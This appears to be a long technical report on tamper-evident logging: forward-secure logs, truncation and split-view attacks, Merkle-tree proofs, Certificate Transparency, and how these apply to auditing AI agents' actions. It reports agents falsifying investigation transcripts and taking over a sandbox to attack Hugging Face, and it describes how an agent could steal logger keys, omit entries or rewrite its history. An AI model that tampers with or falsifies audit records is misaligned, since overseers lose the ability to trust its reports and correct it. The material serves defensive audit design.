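On 3 August they proposed an even broader dataset but said they could publish without it if they explained the gaps. OpenAI initially chose to go without it because collecting the data would take too long. After OpenAI's own test confirmed how much was missing, the company assembled the larger set for their final visit. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

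The additional data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on that last visit, in mid-August, that agents had falsified some of the transcripts.

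## Protecting entries written before a compromise

Besides giving an outsider a hash, a logging machine can protect older entries by changing its secret key. It authenticates each entry with the current key, then switches to a new key and erases the old one. An intruder who later takes over the machine finds only the newest key, which can't be used to forge earlier entries.

A log has forward integrity if an attacker who takes over the logging machine and learns every secret on it still cannot change entries written before the takeover without leaving a discrepancy that a checker can find. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) uses a broader term, forward-secure stream integrity, for a log whose earlier entries the attacker also cannot delete, reorder or add to undetected.

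Forward integrity makes changes to past entries detectable, but it does not keep those entries secret. If the shop's log is in plain text, an intruder can read every command the agent ran, including any customer data in it. Encryption with erased keys would hide the old entries but would not by itself reveal whether any had been deleted. An auditor needs integrity to settle whether the agent deleted the orders table. The shop may want secrecy too, because agents' logs often contain passwords and personal data.

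### How the 1998 scheme works

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a scheme with both properties. It uses a trusted machine to protect the logs of another machine that an attacker might take over. The scheme is for loggers that connect to the trusted machine only occasionally, such as an electronic wallet that connects when it visits a bank's terminal. A logger with a fast, reliable connection at all times could instead send each entry away as it wrote it. A server that runs AI agents is usually online, but its entries still spend some time in memory or on disk before they leave, and an intruder can cut the connection.

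To open a log, the logger and the trusted machine agree on a random starting secret, A₀, which either can generate. If the logger generates it, it sends the secret in an encrypted and signed message, and the trusted machine returns a signed confirmation, which the logger writes to the log. The trusted machine then has a record that the log exists, so an intruder who deletes the whole file cannot pretend there never was one.

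The logger then handles each entry as follows, where j is the entry's number, Dⱼ its content and Wⱼ its type:

1. It derives an encryption key from the current secret: Kⱼ = hash("Encryption Key", Wⱼ, Aⱼ).
2. It encrypts the content with that key, which gives E(Kⱼ, Dⱼ).
3. It extends a hash chain: Yⱼ = hash(Yⱼ₋₁, E(Kⱼ, Dⱼ), Wⱼ).
4. It computes a message authentication code over the new chain value: Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ).
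5. It writes the entry, which consists of Wⱼ, E(Kⱼ, Dⱼ), Yⱼ and Zⱼ.
6. It computes the next secret, Aⱼ₊₁ = hash("Increment Hash", Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ and Kⱼ.

The last step provides forward integrity. Anyone with A₂ can compute A₃, but nobody can feasibly work back from A₃ to A₂, because the hash function is one-way. The trusted machine kept A₀, so it can compute all the later secrets and use them to decrypt and check the log.

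The encryption keys let the trusted machine give an auditor limited access. An auditor who receives Kⱼ can read entry j but cannot derive Aⱼ from it, so they cannot forge the entry's code. Each key is derived partly from the entry's type, so an auditor who asks for a restricted entry under a false type gets a key that doesn't work. The shop could show an auditor its agent's permission decisions without showing the customer records the agent read.

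When the log is complete, the logger writes a closing entry and erases the last secret key, so an intruder who arrives afterwards finds no key.

### Four entries and a break-in

In the table, the shop's agent takes three actions, then an intruder takes over the host and writes a fourth entry. The table leaves out the log's opening records.

| Entry | Content | Secret used | Secret on the host afterwards | Can the intruder forge it? |
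|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "List tables." | A₁ | A₂ | No |
| 2 | "Delete orders." | A₂ | A₃ | No |
| 3 | "Report finished." | A₃ | A₄, which the intruder copies | No |
| 4 | "Read orders." (false) | A₄ | A₅ | Yes |

Suppose the intruder changes entry 2 to a harmless command and recomputes the chain values Y₂ and Y₃ to match. The intruder also needs new codes for Y₂ and Y₃, made with the secrets A₂ and A₃, but the host has erased both secrets. If the intruder leaves the old codes in place, the trusted machine will compute A₂ from A₀ and find that Z₂ does not match the new Y₂.

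Entry 4 will pass every check even though it is false, because the intruder made it with the correct secret. Entry 3 would also be exposed if the intruder had gained control after the logger wrote it but before the logger replaced A₃.

### The definition as a game

Ma and Tsudik credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with the first formal definition, in a 1997 technical report. It describes a game in which the attacker chooses entries and sees the codes the logger produces for them over several key periods. The attacker then breaks in and receives the current key. The attacker wins by producing a valid code from an earlier period for an entry the logger did not authenticate in that period. The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

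Assuming the attacker can choose the entries is realistic when the suspect is an AI agent. Most entries describe the agent's own tool calls, so it largely chooses what the logger records.

In Bellare and Yee's logging scheme, each key covers a period that can include many entries. The logger numbers the entries in each period and ends the period with an entry stating how many there were. Schneier and Kelsey instead replace the key after every entry, which leaves fewer entries exposed when a break-in occurs.

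### Delayed detection and public verification

An auditor may want to check the shop's log while the agent is still working. In the 1998 scheme, the auditor copies the log from the host and recomputes the hash chain, but cannot check the codes without the secrets. The auditor therefore sends the last chain value and its code to the trusted machine, which checks the code. Schneier and Kelsey reason that a correct code on one chain value authenticates every entry before it.

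Ma and Tsudik show how an intruder can exploit this. In the example, after breaking in, the intruder replaces entry 2, recomputes Y₂ and Y₃, adds entry 4 and makes a valid Z₄ with A₄. The trusted machine confirms Z₄, and the auditor accepts the whole log. Z₂ and Z₃ are now wrong, but nobody has checked them. The trusted machine detects the tampering only when it receives the complete log and checks every code, a step Schneier and Kelsey do not mention.

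Their reasoning holds only if the last key was still secret when the logger used it. Encryption offers some protection that Ma and Tsudik leave out. The intruder does not have K₂, so a replacement for entry 2 would probably decrypt to gibberish, but an auditor who checks only the codes would not notice.

*Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) removes the dependence on a trusted machine by using public-key cryptography to separate the creation of a log from its verification. The logger signs entries with private keys that it replaces and erases, and anyone with the public key can check every entry. The shop could therefore let its insurer check the log without giving it a key that could forge entries. Kelsey (2006) wrote in *Interesting bit of a quote*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, that Holt's use of signatures made such logs far more practical.

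### Removing the latest entries

An intruder usually wants to remove the newest entries, because they record the break-in. In the example, the intruder could delete entries 2 and 3 and leave only "List tables." The remaining entry has a correct chain value and a correct code, and the log looks exactly as it did before the agent deleted anything. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack and find that all earlier schemes, including Logcrypt, are vulnerable to it.

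In the 1998 scheme, an intruder who shortens the log can't continue it or close it properly, because either would require A₂, which the host has erased. The log therefore stops without a closing entry. Schneier and Kelsey expect the trusted machine to notice missing entries at its next contact with the logger. Ma and Tsudik object that the machine would need to know how many entries there should be, and most systems write entries when something happens, not at a fixed rate. A crash could also make a log stop early.

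Their solution is a single tag that covers the whole log and changes with every entry. They call the technique forward-secure sequential aggregate authentication. In the simpler version, which uses authentication codes, the logger computes

tagᵢ = hash(tagᵢ₋₁, MAC(Aᵢ, Lᵢ))

where Lᵢ is the new entry. It then replaces Aᵢ as before and erases the old tag and the individual code. After three entries, the host holds only tag₃ and A₄. An intruder who wants to pass off the first entry as the complete log needs tag₁, which no longer exists on the host and which nobody can recompute without A₁. The intruder can either build on tag₃, which commits to all three entries, or start a new tag that will fail the auditor's check.

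The logger keeps two of these tags, made with different secrets. An auditor receives the starting secret for the first tag and can check the log without help. A dishonest auditor could use that secret to forge the first tag and mislead other auditors, but could not use it to forge the second, which only the trusted machine can check. The forgery may therefore go unnoticed until the trusted machine checks the log.

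When a log has a single tag, a failed check shows the auditor that something is wrong but not where. Keeping the individual codes in the file would help locate the change, but the method of combining them is public, so an intruder could combine the codes of the first few entries into a valid tag for a shorter log. In the full version of their paper, Ma and Tsudik study an added property, immutability, that makes it infeasible to derive new valid tags from existing ones.

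Ma and Tsudik also describe a version that avoids delayed detection by using signatures, which anyone can verify. They tested three signature schemes on a laptop with a 1.73 GHz processor. Signing an entry and updating the key took about 6, 12 or 30 milliseconds, depending on the scheme. Verifying a log of 10,000 entries took about 21 seconds with the fastest scheme and five and a half minutes with the slowest.

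Hartung (2017), in *Attacks on Secure Logging Schemes*, broke the two faster schemes and a third called LogFAS. All three had security proofs, but Hartung found flaws in the proofs. His attacks do not concern the version with authentication codes or the slowest signature scheme. For a log of tool calls, 30 milliseconds per entry would hardly matter, because a language model often takes seconds to generate its next call.

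### A system for kernel logs

Speed matters much more for a log of operating system activity, because one tool call can cause thousands of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system for this kind of log. Nitro runs inside the Linux kernel using eBPF, which loads small programs into the kernel after the kernel checks that they are safe.

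Nitro is meant to catch an attacker who starts with limited access and gains administrator rights. The log records the system calls that make up the attack, and the attacker then wants to remove those entries. Some earlier loggers queued new entries and processed them later, which gave an attacker time to alter the queue. Nitro authenticates each entry as part of recording it and immediately replaces the key, so the keys for the incriminating entries no longer exist by the time the attacker controls the kernel.

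The logger starts from a secret state S that it shares with the auditor. After each entry, a keyed function F produces the next state, F(S, 0), and the next key, F(S, 1). The running tag is the bitwise exclusive-or of the authentication codes of all entries so far. Exclusive-or gives the same result in any order, but each entry has its own key, so swapping two entries would still change the tag.

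Nitro also periodically saves a copy of the tag to storage, after combining it with a mask, F(S, 2), that an intruder cannot reconstruct later. The mask corrects a weakness in an earlier system, KennyLoggings, which stored readable tags beside the entries. An attacker could delete the latest entries and present an older tag as the current one.

Zhao and colleagues define security using a game that covers this attack. The attacker chooses the entries and then receives the current key and state, the final tag and every encrypted tag. The attacker wins by producing a log in which any of the original entries is missing or altered, together with a final tag that the auditor accepts. Adding false entries at the end does not count as winning, since no scheme of this kind could prevent it. Against KennyLoggings, the attacker always wins. Zhao and colleagues prove that winning against their scheme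 would require breaking the underlying cryptography or guessing a tag, which is 64 bits long in their implementation.

The saved tags also show where tampering began. The auditor recomputes the tags from the log, and every entry up to the last match is genuine. Zhao and colleagues tested this on an attack that makes 25 system calls, running it 20 times and cutting the log at a random point each time. They also tested it on a recorded attack from a US military research programme. Nitro detected the tampering and identified the unaltered entries every time, but for these tests it saved a tag after every entry, which it does not normally do.

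Tests compared Nitro's speed with that of QuickLog2, the fastest earlier system that made tampering evident. QuickLog2 added between 16% and 895% to the processor time of the programs it monitored. Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better with real applications, such as a web browser and a web server. Much of the gain came from giving each processor core its own key and tag, so the cores could sign entries at the same time.

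The difference in lost entries is probably more important for an audit. A logger that cannot keep up drops entries. In seven stress tests, QuickLog2 lost between 31% and 98% of the log data, while Nitro lost at most 2.2%. Even small losses are awkward, because the check should fail if Nitro drops an entry after adding its code to the tag, just as it would if an intruder had deleted the entry.

A variant called Nitro-R is even faster because it removes repeated entries before authenticating the log. Zhao and colleagues recommend the original for financial systems, government facilities and other places that need a more complete record.

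Neither version can stop an intruder from wiping the disk, so Zhao and colleagues suggest combining their method with storage that the host can add to but not rewrite. HardLog, for example, keeps its log on a separate circuit board. The cryptography would then protect entries during the short delay before they reach the device. Schneier and Kelsey likewise say that only hardware can prevent deletion. They give the example of the astronomer Clifford Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder could not erase the record.

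### How far this protects a record of an agent's actions

Forward integrity protects entries written before the logger is compromised, so it can help even if the agent misbehaves from its first action. Suppose the harness records the shop agent's request to delete the table, replaces the key and only then runs the command. If the agent later gains administrator rights, it cannot change that entry undetected. If the harness instead waits for the result and records both together, the command might give the agent access to the key before the entry is written.

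Some agents have that access from the start. A coding agent that runs with its developer's full privileges may be able to read the harness's memory, including the current key. Its first command could then compromise the logger, and nothing recorded afterwards would be reliable.

The time between key changes matters more for agents than for people because agents act quickly. An agent that makes one tool call every five seconds makes 720 in an hour. If the logger replaces its key hourly, an agent that obtains the key near the end of the hour can rewrite nearly all of that hour's entries. Even with a new key every minute, the nine-second database deletion that Mallett described could have fallen within one period. Ma and Tsudik allow the logger to change keys after a set time, a set number of entries or a combination of the two. Changing the key after every tool call would be safest, and the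 logger should be able to keep up with the rate at which agents make calls.

Forward integrity does not protect entries written after a break-in. Kelsey, looking back on his work with Schneier, warned that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". In the attack on Hugging Face, agents took over a sandbox and ran the attack from it. A logger in that sandbox could have protected the entries it wrote before the takeover, but not its record of the attack.

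An intruder can also hide the time of the break-in by leaving the old entries alone and continuing the log as if nothing had happened. Schneier and Kelsey add that a clever intruder could break in without leaving an entry and stage a fake attack in the log hours later. Investigators would then trust every entry written between the real break-in and the fake one.

The method is much weaker against a dishonest operator because its security depends on the starting secret, A₀, and on erasing old keys. An operator that knows A₀ can compute every later secret, rewrite the log from the first entry and give it valid codes. If the shop runs both the logger and the "trusted" machine, the scheme still protects the shop from intruders, but customers cannot rely on it to detect changes the shop makes to the log.

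Having an outsider choose the starting secret would not solve this, since the logger needs the secret too and an operator that controls the machine can copy it. Public-key schemes have the same weakness. An honest operator can also keep old keys by accident. For example, many agents run on virtual machines, and a snapshot that includes a machine's memory would contain the logger's key at that moment.

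Schneier and Kelsey suggest using their scheme on computers whose owners might want to rewrite history, but that requires hardware that keeps the scheme's secrets from the owner. They also propose that loggers regularly record each other's latest chain values, so that anyone who rewrites one log would have to rewrite the others to match. An operator that ran all the loggers could still do this.

In a 2006 message, Kelsey suggested involving outsiders, for example by giving a company's auditor and the US securities regulator a hash of each week's backup tape.

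## Proving that a log has only been added to

Suppose the shop follows Kelsey's suggestion and sends its insurer a hash of the agent's log every week. During a dispute a year later, the insurer wants to know whether the current log still contains everything that an old hash covered. If the log is a hash chain, the insurer has to process every entry the shop has added since. A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs, which reduces this check to a few dozen hashes, even for a very large log.

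### A tree with eight entries

Suppose the agent's log has eight entries, and entry 3 is the command that deleted the orders table. The logger hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. H₁₋₄ is the hash that covers entries 1 to 4.

| Level | Hashes | How the logger computes them |
|---|---|---|
| Top | H₁₋₈ | From H₁₋₄ and H₅₋₈ |
| Third | H₁₋₄, H₅₋₈ | From pairs on the second level |
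| Second | H₁₋₂, H₃₋₄, H₅₋₆, H₇₋₈ | From pairs on the bottom level |
| Bottom | H₁, H₂, H₃, H₄, H₅, H₆, H₇, H₈ | From the entries themselves |

The top hash depends on all eight entries. The logger signs it together with the number of entries and the time, and this signed statement is called a tree head.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the shop gives the insurer the entry and three hashes: H₄, H₁₋₂ and H₅₋₈. The insurer then works up the tree:

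1. It hashes entry 3 to get H₃.
2. It combines H₃ with H₄ to get H₃₋₄.
3. It combines H₁₋₂ with H₃₋₄ to get H₁₋₄.
4. It combines H₁₋₄ with H₅₋₈ and checks that the result matches the top hash in the tree head.

The three hashes are an inclusion proof. They do not reveal the text of the other seven entries, although the insurer could hash a guess at entry 4 and compare the result with H₄.

Suppose the insurer already had a tree head from when the log contained only four entries, with top hash H₁₋₄. To prove that the eight-entry log extends the earlier one, the shop sends a consistency proof, which here is a single hash, H₅₋₈. The insurer combines it with its own copy of H₁₋₄ and checks that the result is H₁₋₈.

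If the shop had changed entry 3 to "Read orders" in the meantime, H₃ would be different, and so would every hash above it. The shop would then need a value that gave the new top hash when combined with the old H₁₋₄, which collision resistance rules out. Cutting off the latest entries would also fail if the insurer held the tree head for eight entries, because the shop could not show that a shorter log extended the eight-entry log.

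The proof is this short only because four entries fill exactly half of the tree. If the insurer's tree head had covered six entries, the shop would have to send H₁₋₄, H₅₋₆ and H₇₋₈. The insurer would use the first two to recompute the old top hash and all three to compute the new one.

### How the proofs grow

Each time a log doubles in size, the tree gains one level and an inclusion proof gains at most one hash. An inclusion proof needs at most 10 hashes for a log of about a thousand entries, 20 for a million and 27 for 80 million. Consistency proofs grow at the same rate. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives their maximum length for a log of n entries as log₂ n, rounded up, plus one.

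In 2009, Crosby and Wallach tested their version of the tree on a log of 80 million events. About 3 KB of data was enough to prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log. A hash chain would have needed an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 MB. Their proofs are longer than the minimum, partly because they also trace a path to the newest entry.

Adding an entry takes slightly more work with a tree than with a chain, but Crosby and Wallach argue that a chain loses this advantage as soon as somebody audits it. Their prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 if other hardware made the signatures. With a tree, several organisations can share a logger and each check mainly its own entries, and they only occasionally need to compare tree heads.

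### Certificate Transparency

The best-known use of these proofs is for website certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website, and browsers use it to detect impostors. Companies called certification authorities issue certificates, and a browser normally accepts one from any authority it trusts, so a single careless or hacked authority can endanger any site. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), intruders used the keys of the Dutch authority DigiNotar to issue hundreds of certificates in 2011, which motivated the creation of Certificate Transparency.

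Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs of certificates. Its first specification, RFC 6962, dates from 2013. Laurie and colleagues replaced it in 2021 with RFC 9162, which has experimental status. A certificate goes through the following steps:

1. The authority submits the certificate to a log, usually just before issuing it.
2. The log server checks that the certificate comes from an authority the log accepts. It then returns a signed promise to add the certificate, called a signed certificate timestamp.
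3. Within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay, the server gives the entry a place in the tree, computes the new top hash and signs a new tree head.
4. The website presents the promise along with its certificate. Many browsers refuse a certificate unless it comes with promises from at least two logs.
5. Anyone who has the promise can later ask the log for an inclusion proof. If the delay has passed and the log server cannot supply one, the promise is evidence against the log's operator.

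The promise lets the authority issue the certificate without waiting for the next tree head, and the server can add many entries before it signs that tree head. RFC 9162 requires each log to declare its maximum merge delay but sets no upper limit.

The log must also keep the chain of certificates that connects each entry to an accepted authority. Laurie and colleagues include this rule so that an authority cannot avoid blame by submitting an incomplete chain.

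The proofs do not show whether an authority should have issued a certificate. Monitors check for this by reading the new entries and looking for certificates that a website's owner did not request. Anyone can be a monitor, but often only the owner can tell that a certificate is unauthorised.

The tree stores certificates in order of arrival, not by website, so an owner monitoring the log has to download every certificate to be sure of finding all those for one name. *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* (Tomescu, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) estimated that if 30 million owners did this, a log server would need to send 99.5 gigabytes per second. Owners can instead use a service that reads the logs for them, but they then depend on that service not to miss any of their certificates.

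RFC 9162 also warns that a dishonest log could show different people different versions of its tree. It says users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until there is a separate remedy for this problem.

### The unnoticed certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the network addresses of websites for millions of devices. Someone who had a false certificate for 1.1.1.1 and could intercept a device's traffic might be able to impersonate the service.

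Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina CA, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina told Cloudflare that they were for internal testing and that it had entered the wrong addresses. It submitted the certificates to public logs, where anyone could find them, and revoked nine, the first after only 33 minutes. Yet Cloudflare didn't learn of the certificates until September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued.

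Outsiders noticed the problem before Cloudflare did. On 1 September, somebody posted on Hacker News about a possible unauthorised certificate. Cloudflare received private reports on 2 and 3 September, but its staff misjudged both. A public email on 3 September reached the right team, which declared an incident about an hour later. In *Incident Report*, a message to a Mozilla security mailing list that day, Youfu Zhang (2025) identified three certificates that were still valid. By the next day, readers of the list had found other suspicious certificates, including one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle.

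Cloudflare was better placed than almost anyone to find the certificates itself. It operates some of the public logs and sells a monitoring service that warns customers about unexpected certificates. Cloudflare lists three reasons for missing its own:

- Its system did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses.
- It had so many names and certificates that staff could not review them all by hand, and it had not built good enough filters.
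- Because the alerts were so numerous, it had not switched them on for all of its domains.

Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most programs that look up addresses do not, so Fina's certificates could have worked with some of those programs even if Fina had never logged them. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, though it acknowledges that it would probably not see some kinds of interception.

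### A log for agents on a personal computer

*Right to History* (Jing Zhang, 2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what AI agents do on their own computers, where there may be no outside company keeping a log. It presents PunkGo, a program that records agents' actions in the same kind of Merkle tree and can produce inclusion and consistency proofs.

PunkGo runs as an ordinary program outside the operating system's kernel and does not observe system calls, although Zhang calls it a kernel and describes its approach as auditing at the level of the operating system. Agents submit their actions to PunkGo, which checks whether they have permission and enough of their activity budget left. It then adds an entry to the log and returns a receipt with the entry's number and hash. The user can also require human approval for certain actions, in which case PunkGo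 records both the request and the person's decision.

The threat model assumes that PunkGo and the computer's hardware can be trusted, but that the agents, their tools and the network cannot. It does not cover anyone with full administrator rights, who could stop the program, edit its database and rebuild the tree. Zhang says that defending against such a person would require special hardware and copies of the top hash kept outside the computer. PunkGo can export signed tree heads for this purpose, but nothing yet sends them anywhere.

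PunkGo's log can help the computer's owner detect an agent that alters its history, but it can't prove to an outsider, such as an insurer, that the owner has not rebuilt the log. Even the owner's protection depends on how the agent runs, because PunkGo does not isolate agents from the rest of the computer. A coding agent with its developer's full privileges might be able to access the database directly.

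To test whether tampering would be evident, Zhang recorded five actions and then changed the third directly in the database. The changed action's hash no longer matched the tree, and the inclusion proof failed. Zhang did not test rebuilding the tree after the change, which would have removed the mismatch.

The other measurements come from a desktop computer:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time to process an action | 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds |
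| Actions per second | About 400 |
| Size of an inclusion proof with 10,000 entries | 14 hashes, or 448 bytes |
| Time to produce that proof | About 19 milliseconds |

This is fast enough for one person's agents, which Zhang expects to take at most a few thousand actions a day. It would not suit a much larger log, because the program loads every stored hash whenever it adds an entry or produces a proof. This is a fault in the program, since a tree does not require loading every hash. Zhang tried to test a log of 100,000 entries but found it impractical.

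A more serious limitation is that PunkGo records only what agents report. An agent runs a command outside PunkGo and then submits hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks the hashes' format, but not whether they match the actual input and output. An agent could also run a command and submit nothing.

By default, PunkGo does not record actions that it refuses, though recording them is possible as an optional extension. In one test, five of twenty actions exceeded the agent's permissions and did not appear in the log. An investigator would probably want to know about such attempts, since they may be the earliest sign that an agent is misbehaving. Zhang argues that each attempt uses up some of the agent's budget, which discourages repeated probing. But according to the paper's description, PunkGo rejects a forbidden action before it reserves any of the budget, so these attempts seem to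 use none of it.

### Conversations that branch

A consistency proof requires a log to be one sequence that only gets longer. Chatbot conversations often don't fit, because users can edit an earlier question, ask for a different answer or delete a conversation. *VCT* (Verifiable Conversation Transcript; Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for such records. The system covers only chats, not an agent's tool calls.

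The paper's threat model allows for cheating by both the user and the company running the chatbot. A user might invent context to make an answer look worse, or deny having asked a question. The company might alter old messages, give a user's phone and laptop different histories, or leave something out when the user shares a conversation. The threat model does not cover collusion between them. The paper is not entirely consistent about cheating, because its limitations section describes the participants as "honest-but-curious", which usually means that they follow the rules but try to learn more than they should.

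VCT combines hash chains with two levels of Merkle trees:

1. Each question and its answer form one entry, which contains the hash of the entry before it.
2. If the user edits an earlier question, the chain splits at that point. The old branch remains, and the new one starts from the same earlier entry.
3. The final hashes of all the branches form the bottom level of a Merkle tree for the conversation.
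4. The top hashes of all the user's conversations form the bottom level of another tree, for the account.
5. The user's device and the company's server both sign the top hash of the account tree.

When the user continues a conversation, the final hash of that branch changes, so an existing value in the tree changes too. A normal consistency proof would fail, just as it would if somebody had altered an entry. VCT instead has the user's device check each change against rules for that type of change. For a new message, the device signs the new tree only after checking that the branch's old final hash was in the tree it last signed, that the new entry follows from that hash, and that the new top hash is correct. When a user deletes a conversation, the server replaces the conversation's hash with one that depends on the old hash and the time of deletion.

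Xing and colleagues tested a prototype on a laptop. With an almost empty account, each update took about 0.3 milliseconds. With 100 conversations, most updates took about 7 milliseconds, and merging changes from several devices took 18.5. Longer messages slowed the prototype more. In an account with 20 conversations, merging took 58.3 milliseconds with messages of realistic length, compared with 4.4 with very short ones. The hashes, signatures and related data added 0.9% to the storage needed for the realistic conversations. The timings leave out network delays, disk access and the model's response time, which would usually be far longer than any of the times measured.

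The prototype also omits a safeguard in Certificate Transparency. RFC 9162 requires the logger to put one label before an entry and a different label before a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. Xing and colleagues mention only that omitting the labels may make their system incompatible with others, but Laurie and colleagues say the labels are needed for security.

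The two signatures are probably the most useful part of VCT for agents. If the shop's agent uses a model from an outside provider, the shop and the provider could both sign the record of the model's replies, so neither could rewrite it alone. The signatures would be much less useful if one company ran both the agent and the model.

### Where agent logs differ from certificate logs

Certificates are public documents, so a public log can contain them in full. The shop cannot publish an agent's full log if it contains passwords and personal data. It could publish the tree heads alone. Outsiders could then check that the log had only grown, but they could not read an entry and notice that the agent had deleted a table. For the same reason, Xing and colleagues reject public logs for conversations and rely on the user's own devices to do the checking.

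Agent logs also have no obvious party to monitor them. The owner of a website knows which certificates it requested and can search certificate logs for its own name. The shop may know whether it authorised the deletion, but it is a suspect if it blames a software fault and claims on its insurance. The customers whose orders disappeared have no reason to look at the log, and the entry for `DROP TABLE orders` does not name them. In July 2026, Hugging Face would have had good reason to watch for entries about its own servers, but the transcripts that contained them were inside OpenAI.

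An auditor who did have access would still have too many harmless entries to look through, as Cloudflare did. Crosby and Wallach describe a feature that could help, in which the logger marks important entries and each hash in the tree also commits to whether any entry below it is marked. The shop could mark every deletion and give its insurer the marked entries, with a proof that it had left none out. The insurer could skip any part of the tree without marks. This works only if the software marks entries correctly when it writes them, and here that software belongs to the shop.

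Certification authorities have a strong reason to use the logs, because many browsers reject unlogged certificates. A database will delete a table whether or not the command is logged, so an operator that leaves an action out of the log loses nothing at the time.

A certificate log contains the certificates themselves, signed by the authority that issued them, so an entry for an unauthorised certificate is direct evidence of what the authority did. An agent's log normally contains only descriptions of actions, and those descriptions may be false.

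Branching is harder to handle for actions than for conversations. An agent may try several approaches in parallel, or return to an earlier point and start again. PunkGo puts all actions in a single sequence, which shows the order in which it recorded them but not necessarily which attempt each belonged to. VCT preserves the branches, but returning to an earlier message does not restore a deleted table, so an investigator would still need a single timeline of the agent's effects on the outside world. Certificate Transparency does not provide one either, since RFC 9162 does not require entries to be in strict chronological order. Strict order hardly matters for certificates, but it could matter a great deal to an investigator trying to establish whether a person approved the deletion before or after it happened.

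Finally, an agent can do its damage before the entry is in the tree. The certificates for 1.1.1.1 were each valid for a year, so finding one late still left time to revoke it and perhaps prevent an attack. A deletion like the one Mallett described takes seconds and cannot be revoked. If the log had a merge delay of an hour, the only evidence during that hour would be the signed promise to add the entry. When the shop runs both the agent and the log, it issues that promise to itself and can discard it, so the evidence survives only if someone else received a copy in time.

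## Making sure everyone is shown the same log

Suppose an auditor for the shop's insurer and a customer whose order was lost with the table both receive copies of the shop's tree heads in time. Consistency proofs let each of them check that the log they see only grows, but don't show whether they both see the same log.

### Two logs with valid proofs

The shop wants the insurer to pay for an accident that its agent caused, and it wants the customer to blame the company that hosts the database. It therefore keeps two logs, which differ from the third entry onwards.

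| Time | Sent to the auditor | Sent to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Tree head for two entries, top hash 7c02 | The same tree head |
| 10:05 | Entry 3, "Delete orders", and a tree head for four entries, top hash d415 | Entry 3, "Read orders", and a tree head for four entries, top hash 3ba9 |
| 10:30 | Tree head for eight entries, top hash 90ee, with a proof that it extends d415 | Tree head for eight entries, top hash 16f7, with a proof that it extends 3ba9 |

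Every signature and proof in both columns is valid. Showing different logs to different readers is called a split view, and it takes the shop almost no effort because it holds the signing key.

If the auditor and the customer compare their signed tree heads for eight entries, they will find different top hashes. A log can have only one top hash at each size, so the two tree heads prove misconduct to anyone with the shop's public key. Misconduct is harder to prove if the auditor has the tree head for eight entries and the customer has only the one for four. They then have to ask the shop for a consistency proof between the two. The shop can't produce one, but it could blame a broken server for the delay.

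An attacker who steals a log's signing key can create a split view without the operator's knowledge by showing false logs to chosen victims (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015, *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*).

### Fork consistency

Researchers had already studied this problem in shared file storage. *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2004) presents a network file system whose users do not have to trust the server. The system provides a property called fork consistency. As defined in *Building Secure File Systems out of Byzantine Storage* (Mazières and Shasha, 2002), this means that if the server fails to show one user's change to another on time, neither user will see the other's later work.

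Suppose Ann and Ben share a folder, and the server hides Ann's Monday edit from Ben. If it later showed him her Tuesday edit, his software would detect the inconsistency. To avoid this, the server has to hide all her later work from Ben, and hide Ben's work from Ann. They will probably notice as soon as one of them mentions a file that the other can't see.

Fork consistency makes a split permanent, and so easier to notice, but does not prevent it. Consistency proofs have a similar effect on the shop's log. Once the shop has sent out d415 and 3ba9, it can never show the auditor a later tree head from the customer's version, or show the customer one from the auditor's. Ann and Ben can notice a split because they expect to see each other's work. But the auditor and the customer only read the log and may never have heard of each other, so the shop could keep its two versions apart for years.

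### Comparing tree heads

Readers of a log could compare tree heads with each other, a practice known as gossip. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a paper on recording the actions of AI agents, says that Certificate Transparency calls for gossip but leaves the mechanism to future work. Laurie and colleagues also left split views to be addressed separately when they revised the standard.

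Syta and colleagues describe difficulties that help explain why the mechanism remained unsettled. Consulting other parties before opening a page would slow browsing, so browsers usually check afterwards, when an attacker may already have disabled the checks. Asking about a certificate can also reveal which website a person is visiting. An attacker who controls someone's internet connection can block access to every party that would expose the split.

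Comparing views of a log does work in some cases. The Go programming language has a public log of software package hashes, which had more than 50 million entries in February 2026. Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor* monitors this log. Go users can upload the latest tree head stored on their computers, and the service checks it against its own view of the log. But each user has to know about the service and run a command. An agent's log might have only two or three outside readers, and the operator may be the only one who knows who they all are.

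### Cosigning by witnesses

Syta and colleagues propose checking a tree head before readers accept it. Their protocol, CoSi, covers any organisation that issues signed statements, including one that runs a log:

1. The organisation publishes its own key together with the names and keys of a group of independent witnesses.
2. It sends each new statement to the witnesses before issuing it.
3. The witnesses check what they can and add their signatures, called cosignatures.
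4. The organisation attaches the cosignatures to the statement.
5. A reader accepts the statement only if enough witnesses have signed it. The rule might be half of them, or it might give some groups more weight than others.

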